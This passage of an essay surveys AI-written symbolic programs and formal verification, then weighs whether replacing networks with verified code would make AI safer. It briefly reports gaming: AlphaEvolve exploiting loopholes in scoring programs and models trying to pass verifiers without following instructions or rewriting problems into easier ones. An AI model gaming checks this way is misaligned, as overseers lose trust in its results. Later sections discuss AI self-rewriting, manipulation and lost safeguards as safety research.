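| Neural network, 20 million steps of training | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less experience than the networks and handled the altered games well. But it lost at *Pong* by about 12 points, while the network with enough training won by 17. The scores of 100 also overstate how reliably the planner succeeded. In a separate count, it succeeded in five of nine attempts on the normal map and four of nine on the new one. The networks in this comparison used a standard training method that is bad at finding rare rewards. Networks with better ways of exploring had scored tens of thousands of points in *Montezuma's Revenge* years earlier.

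A language model that chose the moves itself did almost as badly as random play. The programs therefore contain knowledge that the model could not use when playing, which suggests that it inferred the rules from the demonstration rather than relying on a skill it already had. It may also have drawn on text about games in its training data, since the single large program for *Montezuma's Revenge* let the player fire bullets, which is common in video games but impossible in this one.

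For *Montezuma's Revenge*, the small programs came to more than 4,000 lines. A much shorter and perfectly accurate program must exist, because an Atari cartridge of the time held only a few kilobytes of code, so it isn't surprising that the game has a symbolic description. The experiment shows how well a language model can search for such a description, but it provides little evidence about whether one exists for faces or ordinary English.

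The programs also rely on another program to turn each screen image into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt that program by hand for each game, which is why they tested only two. In slides about the project, they listed the reliance on objects as a basic limit, since "not everything is nice objects", and suggested combining programs with networks to capture finer details. They also used PoE-World to help train a network. A network trained first inside the written model beat random play in *Pong* after about 200,000 steps in the real game, compared with a million for a network without that earlier training.

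### One life in a survival game

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) made the problem harder by using a game with many more rules, some of them random, and allowing only one attempt at playing it. The game is a version of Crafter, in which players gather wood and stone, make tools and fight zombies. The paper's system, OneLife, received no goals or rewards. A language model explored until the attempt ended, trying to discover as many rules as it could. A language model then proposed laws to explain what had happened.

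Each law has a condition and an effect, so a law about zombies applies only when a zombie is present and predicts only what the zombie does. OneLife uses these limits when it fits the laws' weights. If a zombie moves left while the player moves right, OneLife changes the weights of the laws about movement but not the weight of a law about the player's inventory.

To test the laws, Khan and colleagues mixed the true next state of the game with impossible ones, such as one in which the player had made a pickaxe without the materials. OneLife rated the true state as the most likely 18.7 per cent of the time. With PoE-World's way of fitting weights, the same laws did so 10.8 per cent of the time, and random choice 8.5 per cent. On an average score that gave partial credit for near misses, OneLife did better than the PoE-World version in 16 of 23 scenarios.

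OneLife beat its rival but still failed to pick out the true state in four out of five cases. Fitting the weights of its laws did not improve the states it generated itself. Each needed about 8.8 changes to correct, compared with 8.5 when all the laws kept their original weights. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that generating a complex future state precisely remains difficult.

OneLife's model may still be good enough for some choices. In each of three tests, Khan and colleagues used it to compare two plans they had written, such as making a sword before fighting zombies or fighting at once. It ranked the better plan first every time, though random guessing would do the same one time in eight. In the zombie test, the two plans scored 2.0 and 1.0 in the real game, but the model predicted 2.03 and 1.67, greatly underestimating the difference.

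OneLife depends on a readable description of the game's state even more than PoE-World does. Few complex games offer one, so Khan and colleagues rebuilt Crafter to provide a structured text containing everything needed to compute the next state. The laws can run without a language model once written, but the language model explored the game and wrote them, and a player who met an unfamiliar creature would need it again.

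### Searching for programs nobody has written

A language model can also write programs that beat the best known solutions to a problem, if a computer can score the programs. Google DeepMind showed this in 2023 with FunSearch, which it applied to the cap set problem, among others. This problem asks how many points one can choose from a grid without any three forming a line. The grid has three positions in each direction, and lines may wrap around its edges. In two dimensions, the largest set has four of the nine points. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and the largest set known before FunSearch had 496.

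FunSearch prompted a language model to write a short function that gives every point a priority, rather than the set itself. A fixed program then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line, and counted the points it had added. FunSearch kept the functions that led to large sets and included some of them in new prompts for a better one. After a very large number of attempts, it found a set with 512 points.

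The language model can't have learned beforehand that such a set existed, because nobody knew it did. It also didn't have the answer in a usable form, since most of its suggestions were poor and scoring had to filter them. The result is a short function that runs without any network. People who read another of FunSearch's functions noticed a symmetry in it and used that symmetry to search larger problems.

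AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, extended the method from single functions to whole files of code. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of a 1969 method requires. It also wrote a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that runs out of memory can't use its idle processors until a job finishes, so a good rule keeps memory and processor use in balance. DeepMind reported that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources.

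DeepMind chose this rule over a neural network trained for the same task because the rule performed better and engineers could read and debug it. The problem was well suited to a written program, though, because each computing job's needs are already numbers and a simulator can quickly score any proposed rule on past workloads.

Later systems have tried to search with fewer attempts. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, also from 2025, found a record arrangement of circles in a square after about 150. But all these systems need an automatic score, and a search can exploit any flaw in it. When Terence Tao and three other mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems that year, it sometimes exploited loopholes in their scoring programs instead of solving the problem. For a task such as judging a paragraph of prose, the best available scorer would probably be another neural network.

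### The vericoding benchmark

Checking a program against a formal specification can give a definite yes or no instead of a score. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Tegmark and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 specifications and tested whether language models could write programs and proofs to match. The tasks came from programming exercises, earlier verification benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical software. Most required a single function, and the solutions were typically shorter than 100 lines.

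One task was to add binary numbers, which MIPS had also extracted from a network. Here each number is a list of bits with the smallest place first, so [1, 1, 0] is 3 and [0, 1, 1] is 6. The specification defines the value of a list and requires that

$$\text{value}(\text{add}(a,b))=\text{value}(a)+\text{value}(b)$$

A correct program returns [1, 0, 0, 1], or 9, for these two lists. MIPS had to discover from a network's states that the task involved carrying. The vericoding specification already defines the task as addition, so the model only has to find a method and prove that it works.

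The headline success rates count a task as solved if any of nine language models solved it. Single models did considerably worse:

| Language | Tasks in this comparison | Best single model (%) | Any of nine models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5 | 82 |
| Rust, with a verifier called Verus | 2,166 | 30.9 | 44 |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9 | 27 |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers that fill in many steps of a proof, but in Lean the model has to supply more of them. Each model had five attempts on most tasks and saw the error messages after each failure. The models usually had no trouble writing the program, and most of the difficulty was in the proof.

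A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If a specification for sorting requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from another language. The proofs in those cases are still valid, but they don't show what people had intended to prove.

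### Harder proofs in 2026

Models at first scored lower on later benchmarks. On classical algorithms, whose correctness often depends on a property of a whole data structure, *AlgoVeri* (2026) reported a success rate of 7.8 per cent in Lean after 15 rounds of repair. Some models also tried to pass the verifier without following the instructions. *VeriContest* (2026) tested each part of the job separately on about a thousand problems from programming contests. The best results were 97.5 per cent for writing a program from a description, 57.2 per cent for writing the specification, 13.8 per cent for writing the proof, and 6.8 per cent for doing everything from the description alone.

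By October 2026, the proofs in VeriContest were no longer an obstacle. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 per theorem.

One problem asks for a program that reverses the digits of a number. The program moves digits one at a time from the end of the input to the result, so for 1234 the two numbers go through these stages:

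```
remaining   result
1234        0
123         4
12          43
1           432
0           4321
```

The proof needs an invariant, a statement that stays true at each stage, to cover every possible input. The invariant the model found is that continuing from the current pair of numbers always leads to the expected answer. The model wrote the whole proof, about 150 lines, in roughly two minutes.

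Serbanuta and colleagues work for a company that verifies code for customers, so they have an interest in good results, but Lean checked every proof independently. The jump from 13.8 to 100 per cent reflects a more lenient test as well as better models, because the original test allowed one attempt and the new one allowed up to 40 checks with feedback. When Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the original kind of task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it solved 18 at the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The published answers may have helped it on this task, though there were no Lean proofs to copy.

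Proofs about contest problems are still much simpler than proofs about real software. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 43 collections of code from projects such as cryptographic protocols and distributed systems, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best AI agent satisfied 87 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 collections, and every agent failed to complete the same ten. The agents often failed to find invariants that many parts of a program shared. *Vero* tested models from before Opus 5.5, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so these figures may understate what agents can do now.

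Agents in Vero could write their own code instead of proving properties of the original. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. Those five programs satisfied all 250 specifications, but the same agents could prove only 201 of them for the original code. A program that replaces a network might likewise be easier to prove correct if it ignores the network's method, though it might also run more slowly. Speed can matter even when a proof succeeds. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) found that passing verification and passing runtime tests measure different aspects of a program.

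### What a specification has to contain

AI systems have also written machine-checked proofs in mathematics. In 2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover, working with a separate geometry system, solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. In January 2026, Tao reported that AI systems had solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős more or less on their own, with a proof in Lean. Wesonga's AI-written proof about parity is a smaller example from the same year. Once written, such a proof stays valid even if every network involved is deleted.

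Proving a program correct separates it most cleanly from the network that wrote it, but the proof requires an exact specification of what the program must do. That specification contains the theory of the task, just as a theorem about parity refers to odd and even numbers and a specification for adding binary numbers refers to addition. Nobody has written a comparable specification for recognising faces, so Opus 5.5 could not prove a face-recognition program correct.

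Vericoding has therefore made it much easier to write and check proofs, which is one part of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan. Tegmark is applying it to existing software and said his collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal. None of these benchmarks tests the plan's extraction step, and specifications are still hard to write correctly. In VeriContest, the best model wrote an acceptable specification for only slightly more than half of the problems, even though each came with a clear English description.

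### Revising the programs

A program written by a language model can run without the model until something changes. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes a system that keeps the model available to revise the program. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot must eventually deliver its package and never hit anyone. A language model writes a program that describes the warehouse, and a verifier checks whether the robot's plan meets these requirements. If an obstacle blocks a corridor, the language model revises the description and the verifier checks again. The proposal has not been tested in experiments, but it shows how a network could still be needed for revisions without controlling every movement.

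How much this saves depends on how often the program needs revision. Google can use the same scheduling rule until its machines or workloads change. A warehouse robot might need new code a few times a day. In a conversation, nearly every sentence is new, so a system that called a language model for each new case would call it almost constantly.

The network that is still needed may be small. In a second run, Serbanuta and colleagues let a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, try every theorem and used Opus 5.5 only for the ones Luna failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, and the recorded cost fell by nearly two-thirds. Claude Haiku 5.5, another cheap model, later proved the ten most expensive theorems from that run when it had enough time to reason.

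But the ability to write programs is still stored in a neural network's weights, whatever the size of the model. AlphaEvolve came closest to working on the model it depends on when it sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the family of models that writes its code. According to DeepMind, this shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, but the next version of Gemini was still a neural network.

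## Whether a symbolic replacement would be safer

If recoding worked, the owner of a powerful AI system could replace its network with a program. The program would be safer only if its form helped people rule out bad behaviour. Such a program would take years to read, so people who favour replacement mostly hope to do this with proofs.

### Checking without reading

In August 2026, Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, this took 11 days of largely autonomous work. Anthropic counted 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean. A person reading a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need more than 12 years to read it all. But to accept the result, she only has to read the statement of the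 theorem and trust the program that checked the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to trust software in the same way. Under their plan, an AI system may write the code and the proof but not the checker, so people don't need to trust the AI system. They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it always behaves safely, it must behave unsafely in some situation, which a hostile AI might find.

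This argument is correct, but a proof can exist and still be too long to find. If a program reads 1,000 bits and always gives an answer, trying every input would settle any question about its answers, but there are about $10^{301}$ inputs, far too many to try. When a search for a proof fails, the program may be unsafe, or the search may have been too short.

The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its kernel, the small program that decides whether a proof is valid. A malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* also reports that a set of files called the Collatz repository got past both the kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, through two unrelated bugs.

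Several such checkers now exist, written in different programming languages. If two of them each missed one faulty proof in a million, and their faults were unrelated, together they would miss one in a trillion. That calculation works for honest mistakes but not for an adversary who looks for a hole in each checker, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan has to work against adversaries.

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a joke proof of Fermat's theorem that bypassed the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean can settle some questions by running compiled code. When someone asked for one byte of a text at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Together, these results imply that an empty text is not empty, and anything can be proved from a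 contradiction. A careful reader could have used a standard command to see that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch in five days.

These bugs are embarrassing, but they weaken the case for proofs only slightly. A kernel is tiny compared with a large network, many people can examine it, and each fix applies to every later proof.

### Restricting how a program is built

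Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, made another argument in reply to Byrnes's 2025 post about tires. He wrote that people in any field make complex things secure by restricting how they build them, and that building something by arbitrary methods and trying to secure it afterwards goes badly. He thought there could well be methods that reliably produce benign algorithms, but doubted that anyone could take 175 billion numbers from an unrestricted process and prove them safe.

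His example was the Collatz conjecture, which concerns a very short program:

```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, replace n with n / 2
    otherwise, replace n with 3n + 1
```

Starting from 6, the program goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 before it reaches 1 and stops. Nobody has proved the conjecture that it stops for every positive whole number. Leahy argued that a messy system could easily contain problems like this, and that people should use methods that never produce them. If the programmer replaces "while n is not 1" with "repeat at most 1,000 times", the program obviously stops. In a language that allows only loops with a fixed limit, every program stops, so nobody has to prove it case by case.

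Leahy wrote that "we totally can't prove anything about it", and other commenters corrected him. Mathematicians have proved that for large enough $n$, at least $n^{0.84}$ of the numbers from 1 to $n$ eventually reach 1. Computers have also confirmed the Collatz conjecture for every number up to $2^{71}$, so it holds for any starting number that fits in 64 bits. Leahy replied that he had meant the conjecture itself and changed his wording.

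The second correction matters more for software, because real programs handle numbers of limited size and may need only the limited result. Byrnes suggested hidden backdoors as a better example. A programmer who writes her own code knows that she didn't put one in, but she can't easily rule one out in a program she found on the internet. She may still have left a security flaw in her own code by accident, though flaws are also easier to find there.

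The rule about restricted construction supports writing a new program much more than it supports faithfully translating a trained network. Translation means starting with an arbitrary product and trying to secure it afterwards, which is what Leahy warned against. If the network's method contains something like the Collatz loop, the translation will contain it too. A new program that doesn't use the network's method can follow the restrictions from its first line, as the simpler programs that AI agents wrote in *Vero* suggest.

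The restrictions also have a drawback. Leahy expects to still need neural networks, and proposed writing as much of a system as possible in ordinary code while keeping its neural parts bounded. A critic pointed out that developers often give up legibility to gain capability. Leahy answered that this is a political choice. He is right, but this means his method protects people only from systems whose developers agree to use it.

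### Specifying what people want

A proof can show that a program meets its specification, so it is only as good as the specification. One reader of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan asked how anyone would specify that a photograph contains a dog. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels is a list of 3,145,728 numbers, and the specification would have to separate the lists that show dogs from the rest. The best anyone can do is train a network and use the function it computes as the specification. The reader guessed that this function would fill at least thousands of pages, even when shortened as much as people could manage. A proof that a program matches it would show only that the program agrees with the network.

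Another reader worried about translating English into mathematics. For example, someone might ask for software that won't let anybody fly a plane into a building, and an AI system might turn this request into a formal specification. If the specification contains a huge amount of mathematics, nobody can tell whether it captures the request, and people have to trust the AI system that wrote it. Models do sometimes change the problem they are given. *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) warned that a language model may rewrite a problem as something easier to prove without showing that the two are equivalent.

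In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people write the specification. Omohundro replied to critics that coarse rules are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Some of these rules are short and apply to nearly all software, such as never reading memory outside the permitted range. For dangerous equipment, he would start with rules people already follow, such as those for biohazard laboratories, and turn them into a form a machine can check.

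This reply works well for rules about what happens inside a computer, but less well for rules about the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on part of the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They could rule out certain design errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, since a part could fail or the wind could be stronger than expected.

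Safety is even harder to prove in biology. A DNA synthesiser can be proven to refuse every sequence on a list, but proving that it will never make anything harmful would require a model of what an unfamiliar sequence does in a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, but a human body has tens of trillions of cells.

Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed proving limits on the probability of harm, which is more realistic. Suppose a proof shows that in some model of the world, the chance of harm is at most $\varepsilon$, and the chance that the model leaves out something important is $\delta$. Then

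$$P(\text{harm})\le\varepsilon+\delta$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and $\delta$ is one in a hundred, the combined limit is about one in a hundred. A better proof would hardly lower it, so people would have to improve the model, mostly by experiment, as engineers do now.

Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the difficulty is one of principle. He bases this partly on a proof, from work still in progress, that even simplified forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, the same class as the logic puzzles that make rule extraction hard. Like the other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, so people can still prove useful things about programs written to be easy to check. The problem with the dog is more serious, because no amount of computation helps if nobody can say what to compute.

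### A short learner can become opaque

Some people hope to avoid long specifications by writing a short, elegant learning algorithm they fully understand. Cole Wyeth considers this approach in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. By then, he writes, it isn't clear that starting from a short program has made the system any safer.

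Wyeth also doubted that a short algorithm makes it easy to tell what a system is aiming at. A language model's training objective, giving high probability to the next token, fits on one line. But training can produce a system that pursues something else, as long as doing so scored well. Wyeth suspected that the simplest algorithms that grow into intelligence have the same problem. He concluded that safety has to be designed into the algorithm, and that a complicated algorithm optimising the same thing might be about as safe as a short one.

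The best answer among the comments is that understanding a design can help people block particular failures. One example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous reward that is almost certainly imaginary. If the reward is worth $10^{15}$ and the system gives the promise a probability of $10^{-12}$, the expected value is 1,000, so the system may pay. Suppose its designers can prove that it never gives a reward of size $N$ a probability above $1/N^2$. The expected value is then at most $10^{-15}$, and the trick fails no matter what the system has learned since. But people can only block the failures they have thought of, and a safe system has to avoid every serious one.

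One participant in the 2025 discussion described a more ambitious answer from the early research programme around Yudkowsky. The finished system could be inscrutable, as long as a proof showed it would keep its original goals each time it improved itself. Such a proof would need an invariant, like the one about reversing digits, and would meet Wyeth's objection about noise if it worked. Nobody has found such an invariant for a system with broad abilities, although one commenter thought that AI that can help with the proofs could make the idea worth trying again.

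### Fast improvement after a rewrite

In *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, RicG argued that readability could be dangerous, because a system that improved its own code without new training runs would leave people less time to notice a problem. RicG recommended that no laboratory let a powerful system study itself or a copy of itself, and hoped that networks would become readable enough for people to detect deception but not enough for a system to rewrite itself.

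Seth Herd replied that such a rewrite is only one more route to self-improvement. If the system's aims are bad and it is already more capable than people, it may not need the rewrite. If its aims are good, it should try to keep them, and the rewrite would just make it more capable. He also expected few skills to become more efficient as code.

Stockfish's history partly supports Herd, since volunteers could read and edit every line of the old evaluation function and a network still overtook it. So readable code isn't always easy to improve, at least for people. A machine that could test a million edits a day might do better, but nobody has evidence about that yet.

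Herd's other argument depends on whether good behaviour survives the rewrite. Developers train today's models to refuse dangerous requests, and the resulting safeguards are in the same weights as everything else. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and the network refuses all of those. A rewritten system could help with every dangerous request and still agree with the network 99.99 per cent of the time. Agreement on ordinary requests therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the safeguards carried over, and a rewrite optimised for speed or ability may drop them by accident. A well-meaning system could also make this mistake while trying to preserve its aims, because it may not be able to copy them correctly.

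The safeguards that would be lost aren't very strong, though. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a theoretical result that if training makes bad behaviour rarer but doesn't remove it, prompts can be designed to bring it out. In a rewrite, the owner could replace some trained safeguards with explicit rules, such as never sending a payment without a valid signature, and prove that the new program always follows them. She couldn't do this for "refuse to help with anything dangerous", which has no formal specification. She would have to test safeguards like that from the beginning, as with a new model.

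RicG imagined a system that installs its own rewrite. Tegmark and Omohundro's secure hardware would run only code that comes with a valid proof. If that hardware works, it would remove much of the danger RicG described, but so far it is mostly a proposal.

### Readable goals in an opaque world-model

Some people would accept a partial rewrite, in which the goals are readable but the world-model stays opaque. One reader who proposed this in the 2025 discussion hoped that researchers might find that goals and world-model are separate inside a trained network, and then replace the learned goals with readable ones.

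Today's language models have no such division, and even in a system built with one, the goals would have to use the opaque part's concepts. Imagine a health service whose planning program has one readable goal: choose the plan that leaves the most people healthy. The program's world-model learned the concept "healthy" from medical records, and it really tracks whether a person has a recorded illness. For a town of 1,000 people, the plans compare as follows:

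| Plan | People who are healthy | People with no recorded illness |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 900 | 920 |
| Open a clinic | 950 | 940 |
| Stop keeping records | 900 | 1,000 |

The program selects the plan to stop keeping records. Anyone who read the goal would have approved it, and a test that included only ordinary plans would have found nothing wrong, because the program's concept of health leads to the right choice between the first two plans. A program that searches for the highest score tends to find the cases where its concept differs most from the real thing.

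False beliefs can cause trouble even when the concepts are right. One commenter imagined a system whose goal is to get paperclips, and which comes to believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will make real paperclips if it does some particular thing. Its goal is perfectly readable, but its behaviour depends on this strange belief, which is stored in a part of the system that nobody reads.

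The person who proposed the division accepted the problem with concepts. He thought it might help to aim for corrigibility, meaning that the system lets people correct it or shut it down, because a system with a slightly wrong version of this concept might still let people fix it. He admitted that corrigibility could be even harder to find in a network than human values.

The division would still reduce the work. If the goal uses five concepts, researchers can focus on testing those five and leave the other billion alone. That is a hard research problem, because they would have to test the concepts in unusual situations, including ones that the system might create itself, and each concept may depend on many others.

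### Verified tools and recoded agents

These objections don't apply equally to every program. A compression tool has no goals, doesn't learn after release and never edits itself, so Wyeth's and RicG's arguments don't apply to it. Its specification can also be short. AI agents recently wrote a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing any data below a certain size and then decompressing the result returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a pair of programs that left the data unchanged, so even this specification fails to require that compression make the data smaller, but the omission is easy to notice.

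*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break this library in April 2026. A Claude agent ran the library nearly 106 million times on deliberately awkward inputs and found no memory faults in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the size recorded for its contents was several exabytes. The code that reads this size had no proofs.

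The agent also found a fault in the Lean runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserved $24+n$ bytes, but a 64-bit number starts again from zero after $2^{64}-1$. If a file's stated size was $2^{64}-1$ bytes, the runtime reserved only 23 bytes and then tried to read far more into them. The proofs had assumed that the runtime was correct. Both faults were outside what anyone had proved, and the verified part held up well.

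A fully recoded agent would face all of the objections. It would need a specification for its behaviour in a world nobody can model exactly, its learned knowledge could become opaque again, and it might be able to edit its own code. Using code would mainly help with the parts whose correct behaviour people can state.

People can get some of the benefit without recoding the agent. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested requiring an inscrutable AI system to supply a proof for each dangerous action it recommends. The agent stays a network, and a small verified program stands between it and, say, a DNA synthesiser. That program needs a specification only for the actions it controls. It can't stop the agent from causing harm in other ways, such as by persuading a person to do something, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to manipulate people.

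One reviewer noticed a further gap in their full plan. Training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it. If powerful hardware ran only proven software, nobody could train the networks the plan extracts its programs from, unless the training software came with a proof that nothing harmful could get out.
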